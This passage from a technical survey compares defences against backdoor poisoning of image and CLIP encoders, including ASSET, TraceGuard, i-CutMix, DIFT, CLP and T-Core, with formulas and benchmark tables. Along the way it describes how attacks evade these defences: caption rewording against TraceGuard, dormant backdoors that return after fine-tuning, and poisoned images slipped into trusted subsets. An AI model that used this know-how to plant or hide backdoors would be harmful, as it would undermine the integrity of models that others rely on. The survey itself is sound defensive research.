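If an encoder doesn't separate the poisoned images, a defender can train a second network to do so. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for both labelled and unlabelled data. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's shape, but it needs a base set of 1,000 images that the defender knows are clean, which can be unlabelled. The student-network defence used far more trusted data, a quarter of ImageNet-100 (about 32,000 images), while PatchSearch needs none.

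ASSET trains a detector network f with two opposing goals. Let V be the variance of the network's outputs for one image, which is zero when all the outputs are equal and large when one stands out. For four outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, it is 3. Training lowers V on the clean base set B and raises it on the suspect dataset D:

$$\min_f \;\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} V(f(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} V(f(x))$$

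The program alternates between the two goals, taking one step on a batch from B and the next on a batch from D. Clean images in D resemble those in B, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. No image in B contains the trigger, so the first step doesn't offset the second for poisoned images, and their variance grows. The defender then deletes the images with unusually high variance.

This simple version fails when few images are poisoned. At a 0.5% poison rate, a batch of 200 contains one poisoned image on average, which hardly affects the step. It also fails when the network learns the trigger slowly, because long training lets the network memorise individual images and then give a high variance to everything in D, clean or poisoned.

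Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that picks out suspicious images before each step on D. A small network with 128 hidden units takes the backdoored encoder's features as input and is trained to output 0 for images from B and 1 for images from D. Its output for a clean image in D is uncertain because similar images in B are labeled 0. A poisoned image has no counterpart in B, so its output is close to 1. Only the images with outputs closest to 1 are used in the step that raises the variance, which leaves out most clean images.

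To decide how many images to delete, ASSET sets aside the half with the highest variance, fits a normal distribution to the rest, and removes every image that would be extremely unlikely under that distribution. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate, but that rate must be below one half.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET and seven earlier detectors in 56 settings that covered supervised, self-supervised and transfer learning. When adapted to self-supervised learning, the earlier detectors each found fewer than 26% of the poisoned images on average. Pan and colleagues report that ASSET's average detection rate was 69.3% higher than that of the best earlier detector.

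Some of the attacks in these tests hardly worked. Pan and colleagues found that patch triggers succeeded less than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among ten classes, even with half of the target category poisoned. Li and colleagues got 33% to 53% with a smaller share of poisoned images. Detecting the poison from a failed attack does not protect anyone, but it would suggest that a defense can find poison without a strong backdoor. ASSET may depend less on a strong backdoor than PatchSearch does, because it compares suspect images with clean ones.

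ASSET caught only 7.1% of the images poisoned with Zhang and colleagues' invisible trigger, and it flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. They describe this test as having a "100% poisoning rate" but don't make clear what the percentage refers to. If nearly the whole dataset was poisoned, the test violated ASSET's assumption that at least half of it is clean, and the failure would be weak evidence of how ASSET performs in more realistic cases.

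The base set is another weak point. Pan and colleagues drew theirs from the test set of the same benchmark, so it closely matched the clean training images. A developer who scraped the web would have to vet 1,000 images that represent the whole collection. If the base set contained no owls, nothing would offset the growing variance of the clean owl images, and ASSET might delete them.

Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a perfect detector exists. For two distributions P₁ and P₂, the lowest possible total error of a detector depends on the total variation distance between them, which is 1 when they don't overlap:

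$$\text{lowest error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \lVert P_1 - P_2\rVert_{TV}\big)$$

If poisoned images never occur naturally, the distance is 1 and the error is zero. But this doesn't give a defender a way to find the perfect detector from 1,000 clean images.

### Measuring the distance to the neighbours

Another approach takes less computation and uses only the distances between embeddings. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) developed it for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They found that poisoned images have embeddings that are close together and far from all others, so their test treats each poisoned image as an outlier.

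The trick is to compare images within small random batches. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 that contains one poisoned image contains no other about 90% of the time. The poisoned image has lost its companions, and its nearest neighbours are clean images a long way off. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, d_k, with k = 16 in one of their illustrations. A refinement called the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

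$$\text{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here N_k(q) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of q. An image scores about 1 if its surroundings are as dense as those of its neighbours, and 2 if its neighbour distances are twice as long as theirs. Another variant, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the data vary around that neighbour, so with ten dimensions a ratio of 2 becomes 1,024.

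Huang and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of their results on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images:

| Trigger | Encoder | Attack success | AUC, neighbour distance | AUC, SLOF | AUC, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, false caption | ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
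| Square, true caption | ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Square, false caption | ViT-B | 99.8% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Square, true caption | ViT-B | 19.0% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Slight warping | ViT-B | 12.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Blended-in picture | ViT-B | 95.8% | 99.7% | 88.4% | 84.5% |

The shape of the trigger matters little here, since the detector never looks for a patch. Detection is weak in the row with true captions on a ViT-B, which is also the closest to image-only poisoning, where the attacker has to start from pictures that really show the target. The backdoor was also weak in this case, but that can't fully explain the poor detection, because the warping attack was even weaker and was easy to detect. A defender can avoid the problem by searching with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data, much as Tejankar and colleagues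 did with a ViT-B.

Deleting the 10% of the data with the highest DAO scores and retraining reduced attack success to below 1% for most triggers. For the square trigger, deleting 1% was enough. Deleting 10% hardly hurt accuracy, probably because CC3M contains a lot of junk, such as placeholder pictures for images that are no longer available. Detection took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards.

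The detector also found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Nobody seems to have planted them, but they still created a backdoor. Pasting a pattern reconstructed from a published CLIP model onto other images made the model match 98.9% of them to the cake.

Higher poison rates should make the test harder, because a poisoned image is then more likely to share its batch with other poisoned images. With k = 16, this would become a problem at a rate of about 1.6%, where a batch contains 16 poisoned images on average. But Huang and colleagues report reliable detection at rates up to 10%, so the scarcity of other poisoned images in a batch may not fully explain why the test works, or a larger k may compensate.

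Applying the method to image-only encoders is more speculative. When CLIP is trained on false captions, a poisoned image's caption names the target whatever the image shows, which helps to set it apart. Image-only training has no captions, so a poisoned image of a Rottweiler may lie near clean images of Rottweilers. A batch of 1,024 from ImageNet-100 also contains only about ten images per class, so even a clean image's sixteenth-nearest neighbour belongs to another class, and the defender would at least need to choose k again.

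### A failed re-run

Another team got much lower scores with the detector. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it on 19 attacks, and it caught 7.4% of the poisoned examples on average. On the square trigger, it caught 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 5.0% of the clean ones, so it did no better than deleting pairs at random.

A badly chosen threshold can't account for this. Let m be the share of poisoned pairs missed when the detector flags 5% of clean ones. Each missed pair ranks below at least 5% of the clean pairs, so

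$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - 0.05\,m$$

With the original AUC of 99.86% for SLOF and DAO, m is at most 2.8%, and the detector should have caught at least 97% of the poison. The scores themselves must therefore have differed between the two experiments. Li, Xiao and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 pairs, whereas the original experiments used 2.3 million. They also study defenders who filter the data before training a model. If they computed the distances with an encoder that had never been trained on the poisoned data, it would not have learned to respond to the square, and the poisoned images would not have been outliers. As with PatchSearch, the original figures come from the detector's developers, and the poor ones come from a team with a competing method.

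### Looking for what an attack cannot hide

TraceGuard, the competing method, starts from the idea that an attacker can disguise each poisoned example but not the examples' combined effect. Li, Xiao and colleagues formalise this with a bound. Suppose the attack succeeds only if it changes the model's behaviour by at least κ. Let p be the poison rate, n the number of patterns that the poisoned examples share (such as a trigger), and R the part of the change that no shared pattern explains. At least one pattern must then have an influence I of

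$$I \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa - |R|}{p\,n}$$

The fewer examples the attacker poisons, the more influence a shared pattern needs. But a defender who hasn't trained the model can't measure this influence, so TraceGuard relies on six indirect signs computed with public encoders. One of them, neighbour support, takes the images most similar to image i and checks whether their captions resemble its caption:

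$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,N_k(i)} \text{sim}(\text{caption}_i, \text{caption}_j)$$

A low value means that an image looks like its neighbours but has an unrelated caption. Other signs include phrases that recur across captions. TraceGuard ranks all image-caption pairs by several combinations of the six signs and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across the 19 attacks, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

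All six signs involve text, so TraceGuard can't work on unlabelled images alone. Two of the 19 attacks were designed for image-only training, and for these Li, Xiao and colleagues added a caption with the class name to each image, which a defender without labels couldn't do. TraceGuard caught all the poisoned images in both cases, but one of the attacks had a success rate of only 0.02% even without a defence. The other attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, but TraceGuard also removed 10% of the clean images.

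Low poison rates would also be an obstacle. In a test that varied the rate for one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. The standard image attack uses 0.5% or 1%. TraceGuard also deleted 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in one assembled from several sources.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. Against one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. When Li, Xiao and colleagues deleted only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they deleted all the poison.

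Tests against attackers who knew how TraceGuard works give some support to the idea behind it. One attacker reduced the detection rate to 1%, but the changes also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. Another did better by varying the wording of the captions, which reduced the detection rate to 12.7%, and the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering.

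## Is it better to remove poisoned images or to train so that triggers do not take hold?

A developer who doubts that a search will find every poisoned image can instead change the training so that the encoder learns less from them. Tejankar and colleagues tested one simple change, i-CutMix, alongside PatchSearch and found that i-CutMix stopped most of the attack without any search.

### Pasting pieces of other photographs into training images

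i-CutMix adapts CutMix, a technique for supervised training, to data without labels. During training, the program cuts a random piece out of one image and pastes it on another. It then trains the encoder to match the composite to both images, in proportion to how much of each is visible:

$$L = \lambda\,\ell_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_2$$

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the ordinary losses for matching the composite to the first and second image, and λ is the share of the composite that shows the first image. If the pasted piece covers 30% of the composite, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

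The table shows the results for the ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, averaged over ten targets:

| Training data and defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Patched accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 70.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| Clean data, i-CutMix | 75.6% | 74.4% | 0.3% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 70.6% | 46.9% | 34.5% |
| Poisoned data, i-CutMix | 75.6% | 72.2% | 4.9% |
| Poisoned data, PatchSearch | 70.2% | 64.5% | 0.8% |
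| Poisoned data, both | 75.2% | 74.2% | 0.4% |

PatchSearch is better than i-CutMix at stopping the attack. An attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 40% of the time against i-CutMix, but about 8% of the time after PatchSearch.

i-CutMix gives higher accuracy, even on images with the trigger. An encoder trained on composites copes much better when something covers part of the picture. Pasting the square on test images cost the ordinary clean encoder six points of accuracy, but the clean encoder trained with i-CutMix lost only about one.

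The ranking was the same at a 1.0% poison rate, where attack success fell from 51.2% to 8.8% with i-CutMix, 1.5% with PatchSearch and 0.8% with both. The gain in accuracy was about five points for both versions of MoCo but at most half a point for BYOL.

With Rottweilers as the target, Qian and colleagues also found i-CutMix more accurate than their re-run of PatchSearch. The re-run had deleted far too many clean images, but the finding doesn't depend on that problem, because i-CutMix is also more accurate than the original PatchSearch. PoisonCAM combined with i-CutMix was the most accurate.

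A developer who uses both PatchSearch and i-CutMix should add i-CutMix only to the second training, because PatchSearch needs an encoder with a strong backdoor. Without a particular reason to suspect an attack, i-CutMix alone is the better routine precaution. On clean data, i-CutMix raised the ViT-B's accuracy by five points, while PatchSearch lowered it by about one.

### Why real crops help and black boxes do not

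Tejankar and colleagues varied what the program pastes, using the ViT-B with Rottweilers as the target:

| What the program pastes | Accuracy on unaltered images | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 1,412 |
| Crop of another image, weighted loss (i-CutMix) | 75.6% | 268 |
| Crop of another image, ordinary loss | 71.4% | 104 |
| Black box | 71.5% | 1,333 |
| Random noise | 70.5% | 1,480 |

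i-CutMix can't work merely by covering the trigger, since a black box would cover it too. The weighted loss accounts for most of the gain in accuracy but isn't needed for the defence. False positives were even lower without it, although one target is too few to show that this is a real difference.

Tejankar and colleagues think the pasted crops force the network to use the whole image instead of one small region. To check this, they compared how strongly ordinary patches, such as wind chimes, affect clean encoders trained with and without i-CutMix. Training with i-CutMix reduced the sum of each category's highest poison score by 71% for a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL and by 45% for the ViT-B.

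Another possible explanation for these results is that i-CutMix spreads the trigger across categories. Some of the pasted crops come from poisoned photographs, so they put the trigger on pictures of lorries and teapots, which weakens the link between the trigger and a single category that the attack relies on. Black boxes and noise can't do this because they never contain the trigger. The test with ordinary patches can't distinguish between the two explanations, because i-CutMix also spreads wind chimes across other categories. An experimenter who knows which images are poisoned could test this explanation by taking crops only from clean ones.

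Both teams tested i-CutMix only against square triggers. It may be weaker against a faint pattern spread over the whole image, as in CTRL, because a pasted crop leaves much of the pattern visible.

Blurring may work better against CTRL. Chen and colleagues found that leaving Gaussian blur out of the usual image augmentations raised CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 11% to 40% for MoCo v2, and from 13% to 68% for BYOL. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the blur.

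Other changes to training lower accuracy much more. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that puts two pictures side by side and relies on random crops that show only one of them. Requiring each crop to cover most of the image reduced attack success from 82.3% to 0.5%, but it also reduced accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%.

### Training a clean copy of the encoder

Another option is distillation, the defence in which Saha and colleagues use trusted images to train a student network to imitate the backdoored encoder. The student learns how similar each image is to a random set of other images, called anchors. For an image x, the program computes its similarity to each anchor in the original encoder's embedding space and turns the similarities into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. It does the same with the student's embedding of x to get q₁, q₂ and so on. Training then minimises the difference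 between the two distributions:

$$L = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The loss is zero when the student places x in the same relation to the anchors as the original encoder does. The method needs no labels. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 at a 1.0% poison rate, with trusted data as a share of ImageNet-100:

| Defence | Trusted data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Patched accuracy | False positives with trigger |
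|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | 0% | 49.4% | 45.9% | 50 |

With 5% trusted data, the student no longer had the backdoor, but it was so inaccurate that it misclassified more images with the trigger than the undefended encoder did.

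A developer with that much trusted data could also discard the rest and train only on the trusted part. In an early version of their paper, Saha and colleagues compared the two options with 25% trusted data and a linear probe trained on all the labels. Distillation reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for training on the trusted part alone, so the backdoored encoder still contains useful information that distillation can transfer.

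Distillation does not depend on finding the trigger, so it helps against attacks that PatchSearch misses. It reduced the success rate of Chen and colleagues' side-by-side attack to below 1%, but again with a large loss of accuracy. However, *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later detector, says that clean data resembling the training set is typically unavailable in practice.

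### Fine-tuning and masked autoencoders

People who use an encoder for a particular task usually have some clean labelled images, and they can fine-tune the whole network on these instead of fitting only a linear probe. For the backdoored ViT-B, this raised accuracy on patched images from 46.9% to 63.3%.

But the 686 remaining false positives amount to an attack success rate of about 14%, nearly three times the rate with i-CutMix. A higher learning rate could erase more of the backdoor, but Tejankar and colleagues warn that the network would lose useful knowledge and overfit to the new task. Each task would also need its own copy of the network. Fine-tuning is more useful as an addition to the other defences. After PatchSearch and i-CutMix, it raised accuracy from 75.2% to 78.1% and slightly reduced false positives, from 19 to 17.

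A developer could also choose a training method that resists the attack to begin with, such as a masked autoencoder. Tejankar and colleagues compared an undefended masked autoencoder with a MoCo v3 encoder protected by both PatchSearch and i-CutMix. They trained both on poisoned data and fine-tuned them, averaging over four targets:

| Labelled images used | Encoder | Accuracy on unaltered images | Patched accuracy | False positives with trigger |
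|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Masked autoencoder | 65.7% | 53.8% | 98 |
| 1% | MoCo v3, defended | 78.2% | 76.8% | 17 |
| 10% | Masked autoencoder | 84.0% | 75.6% | 40 |
| 10% | MoCo v3, defended | 84.9% | 83.0% | 11 |

The masked autoencoder is much less accurate when labels are scarce, and this does not seem to be specific to the experiment. Among publicly released encoders trained on the full ImageNet, it reached 51.5% accuracy after fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, compared with 64.5% for MoCo v3. With all the labels, it was slightly ahead, at 83.5% to 83.0%.

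The comparison favours MoCo v3, which had two defences while the masked autoencoder had none. Even so, the attack success rate against the masked autoencoder was only 2%, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who expects users to have plenty of labelled images and to fine-tune the whole network.

### DIFT: finding the poison during training

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combine filtering with a change to the training. Their method interrupts training to find the poisoned images, weakens the backdoor, and then continues without those images:

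1. After each epoch, the program measures the distance d_k from each image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. The images with the smallest distances lie in the densest regions and become suspects.
2. It compares each suspect with ten known clean images, or anchors, from every class, and finds the class whose anchors are closest on average. Clean images should lie near the anchors of some class, so only suspects far from every class stay on the list.
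3. It keeps only the suspects that it flags again in later epochs, until the list stops changing.
4. It adds similar images to the list, using label spreading, a method that passes labels from a few examples to their neighbours.
5. It fine-tunes the encoder on the listed images to push their embeddings apart, then resumes training on the rest of the dataset.

Leaving out a small constant, the loss in the last step is

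$$L = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

where x₁ to x_n are the embeddings of the listed images. The first term rewards distance between them, and the second, with weight β, keeps the embeddings from growing without limit.

The main tests used CTRL at a 1% poison rate. Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with two defences from *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). One deletes the densest clusters and retrains the encoder, and the other also prunes suspicious channels. The table gives attack success rates for five of the nine settings:

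| Dataset and method | No defence | Density filter | Filter and pruning | DIFT | Accuracy, no defence → DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 87.4% → 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 46.1% → 45.4% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% | 50.2% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% | 48.8% → 45.5% |
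| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% | 49.0% → 44.6% |

DIFT removed much more of the backdoor than either alternative, but accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by three to four points. The density filter alone caused a similar loss, so the drop may come from deleting clean images.

The fine-tuning step was essential. Without it, attack success on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was still 86.4%. An encoder that has learned a backdoor can evidently keep it after the poisoned images are removed. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM avoid this by training a new encoder from scratch.

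Zhu and colleagues neither cite PatchSearch nor compare DIFT with it. The published results are not directly comparable either, because the ImageNet-100 tests of DIFT used CTRL on 64×64-pixel images, while those of PatchSearch used square triggers on full-size images. In principle, DIFT has an advantage against CTRL because it doesn't have to cut out a trigger. But it needs trusted images sorted by class, about 1,000 of them for ImageNet-100, so it does not suit a defender without labels.

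DIFT also depends on poisoned images lying unusually close together. *DEFUSE* says that local density does not reveal backdoors in encoders trained only on images, but it is criticising a test that looks for isolated images, while DIFT looks for crowded ones.

The theory that Zhu and colleagues offer for this crowding is weak at realistic poison rates. Their bound on the distance between embeddings depends on the poison rate γ and the backdoor's strength C through the term

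$$(1-\gamma^2)D + \frac{\gamma^2 D}{C}$$

where D limits how far apart two input images can be. At a 1% poison rate, γ² is 0.0001, so even an infinitely strong backdoor lowers this term by only 0.01%. The case for DIFT therefore rests on its experimental results.

### What a list of suspect images is good for

i-CutMix, distillation and fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without revealing that anyone planted one. The poisoned images stay in the collection, ready for the next training run. PatchSearch, PoisonCAM and DIFT produce a list of suspects, which Tejankar and colleagues consider valuable where the source of the poison matters.

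A person could check the roughly 1,570 images on an average list from the original PatchSearch experiments in about an hour, at two or three seconds per image, and restore most of the clean ones. If the developer has kept the web address of each image, they may find that the poisoned ones came from the same account or site. The developer can then remove everything else from that source, including any poisoned images the search missed, and warn others who collected data there.

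Once a developer has recovered the trigger from the patches that PatchSearch or PoisonCAM cuts out, they can paste it on ordinary images and measure whether the retrained encoder still responds to it. With i-CutMix alone, they have no trigger to test with and cannot tell whether the remaining attack success rate is 5% or 50%.

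## Can a backdoor be suppressed by masking activation channels?

Distillation and fine-tuning remove a backdoor by retraining the whole network. Switching off only the parts that respond to the trigger would take much less computation. Each activation channel in a convolutional layer has its own weights, so a defender can set one channel's weights to zero without changing the others. If the backdoor depends on a few channels that ordinary images hardly activate, removing those channels should stop the attack and barely affect accuracy.

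Researchers call suppressing channels "pruning", or "masking" if the program multiplies each channel's output by a number between 0 and 1. (PoisonCAM's masks hide pixels instead.) Pruning doesn't require the original training images, so it suits someone who has downloaded a trained encoder, but it is hard to find the right channels to suppress.

### The change a trigger causes

A defender who knew the trigger could run the same images through the network with and without it and see which channels react. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a measure for this, the trigger-activated change. For channel k of layer l, N clean images x and a trigger t, it is

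$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(x\oplus t)\big\rVert_2$$

where F is the channel's output. Suppose a channel outputs a grid of four values, which are 0, 0, 1 and 1 for a clean photograph and 3, 4, 1 and 1 for the same photograph with the trigger. The differences are 3, 4, 0 and 0, so the change for this photograph is √(9 + 16) = 5. The trigger-activated change is the average over all the photographs.

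Zheng and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activation in a ResNet-18 classifier that they had backdoored themselves. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, which would help a defender choose which ones to mask. But in practice a defender doesn't have the trigger, so they have to rank the channels by some other quantity and hope it picks out the same ones.

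### Removing channels that stay quiet on clean images

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the idea that a network with a backdoor must have had capacity to spare. It learned to recognise the trigger without getting worse at its ordinary task, so the channels that recognise the trigger may do little on ordinary inputs. Their pruning procedure has three steps:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
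2. Remove the channel with the lowest average, measure accuracy, and continue with the next lowest.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, such as 4%.

At first, pruning has no effect, because the least active channels respond to neither clean images nor the trigger. It then removes the channels that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate drops sharply. After that, it starts to remove channels the model needs for clean images, and accuracy falls. The defender can see accuracy but not attack success, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy starts to fall.

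Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the channels in the layer before attack success fell sharply in three backdoored networks. When they stopped removing channels, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic sign detector.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats pruning. An attacker who controls the training can make the network use the same channels for clean images and for the trigger, so that no channel is idle on clean images but active on the trigger. Their defense, fine-pruning, therefore fine-tunes the network on clean data after pruning it. In the best case, this reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4%.

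The attack on self-supervised encoders may have much the same effect without special effort by the attacker. The pasted square gives an image an embedding like a Rottweiler's, so the channels near the encoder's output that respond to the square should include those that respond to Rottweilers, which also activate on clean photographs of dogs. Some channels may respond only to the square, but they are probably in earlier layers, which Fine-Pruning does not prune.

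### Scoring channels from the weights alone

Zheng and colleagues wanted a score that requires no images at all. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the network's output, so some channels must be very sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. An exact value is hard to compute for a deep network, but the weights give an upper bound:

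$$\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}\big\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here w_k holds the weights of channel k, and σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product covers all earlier layers, so it is the same for every channel in a layer. The defender can therefore ignore it and compare only the norms of the channels' own weights, written σ_k below.

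Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, or CLP, removes the outliers in each layer. With μ as the mean of these norms and s as their standard deviation, it removes channel k if

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s$$

The defender has to choose u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

In a made-up layer with 64 channels, 31 have a norm of 0.9 and another 31 have a norm of 1.1. One channel that responds to the trigger has a norm of 2.0, and a harmless one that responds to sharp edges has a norm of 1.4. The norms have a mean of 1.022 and a standard deviation of 0.165.

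| u | Threshold | Channels that CLP removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | Trigger channel and edge channel |
| 3 | 1.52 | Trigger channel |
| 5 | 1.85 | Trigger channel |
| 6 | 2.01 | None |

Any u from 3 to 5 works here. But if the backdoor is spread over four channels with norms of 1.2, and the other 60 are split evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the threshold for u = 3 is 1.34 and CLP removes nothing. The rule can find a backdoor only if it is concentrated in channels with unusually large weights.

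In supervised classifiers, masking channels often seems to suppress a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the bound and the trigger-activated change. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%.

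But a large bound shows only that a channel could react strongly to some input, which may not be the trigger. The best u also depends on the network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, but that value did not work for the others. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4, but a defender without the trigger cannot check whether it works on their network.

### Learning which channels a task needs

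*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes T-Core, a framework that searches for channels useful to the user's own task rather than for backdoor channels. It treats the remaining channels as suspect. T-Core is meant for someone who trusts neither the encoder they downloaded nor the labelled images they have for their task.

T-Core first picks a subset of images that are probably clean. Within each class, it clusters the images by their activations in several layers and keeps those that fall in the largest cluster in every one of these layers. It then selects the 1% whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer, and gradually adds more images to this core. This assumes that most images in each class are clean.

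Next, T-Core trains a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and damages the encoder on purpose. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the channels and hold less than 1% of the encoder's parameters. The change makes the loss ℓ on the labelled images as large as possible, until accuracy has dropped to a set level:

$$\max_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

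Here h is the encoder and classifier together, and D is the user's dataset. T-Core then freezes all of the weights and gives each channel a mask value m between 0 and 1, starting at 1. It adjusts only the mask values to win back accuracy on the trusted subset:

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{trusted}}}\big[\ell(h_m(x), y)\big]$$

Channels that help to classify clean images should keep high values, while the others can drop towards zero. T-Core goes back to the original, undamaged encoder and marks the 10% of channels with the lowest values as untrusted. It can remove these channels, or give them new random weights and train them together with the classifier.

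A channel can be useless for traffic signs and essential for dog breeds, so users with different tasks would each need to filter the encoder for their own task. The mask also depends on the quality of the trusted subset. In a test with poisoned labelled data, an attacker who knew how T-Core chose its images, and could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, got 38 poisoned images into the initial core. The attack then succeeded 92.5% of the time.

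The three methods ask for different things:

| Method | Clean images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Required | Required for the stopping rule and for fine-tuning |
| CLP | Not required | Not required |
| T-Core | Selected from untrusted data | Required for the user's task |

Only CLP, like PatchSearch, is open to a defender with no labels and no trusted data.

### Results on pretrained encoders

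CLP works much less well on the encoders that Zhang and colleagues tested. They used two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE, in which the attacker trains the backdoor directly into the encoder. They tried every u from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and no value gave both high accuracy and low attack success. Accuracy and attack success fell almost together as u decreased, so removing the backdoor also removed much of the accuracy.

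To find out why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the bound against the trigger-activated change for channels in the last four convolutional layers. The two were correlated in a supervised classifier but not in an encoder backdoored with DRUPE. They conclude that the encoder's backdoor depends on more widely scattered channels, as in the example with four slightly enlarged ones.

CLP seems to do better when the attacker only supplies poisoned photographs and so has less control over where the backdoor ends up. With u = 3 and ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, it is fairly effective against the pasted square and CTRL, but not against BadEncoder. It does worse on ImageNet-100. A defender with a few clean images but no labels can also plant a second backdoor with their own trigger, then train the encoder to ignore it. This tends to weaken the attacker's trigger as well.

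Fine-Pruning has trouble with attackers who hide the backdoor. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, describe an attack in which the attacker plants a backdoor in a pretrained encoder and then suppresses it, so that it stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They tested Fine-Pruning on a ResNet-50 that a user adapts to classify aerial and satellite images:

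| What the user does | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the encoder | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Prunes it, then fine-tunes | 92.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-tunes it, then prunes | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tunes, prunes and fine-tunes again | 92.4% | 47.6% |

Pruning after fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points. Fine-tuning again to recover the accuracy also brought back much of the backdoor. The pruned network evidently still contained enough of the backdoor for training on clean data to restore it.

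Jin and colleagues trained the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor at the same time, and they think this embeds both in the same features. That would make the attack similar to the one Liu and colleagues designed against pruning in 2018, except that here fine-tuning helps the attacker. But the ResNet-50 had been trained on labelled ImageNet images, so the test is weak evidence of how well Fine-Pruning would work on a self-supervised encoder.

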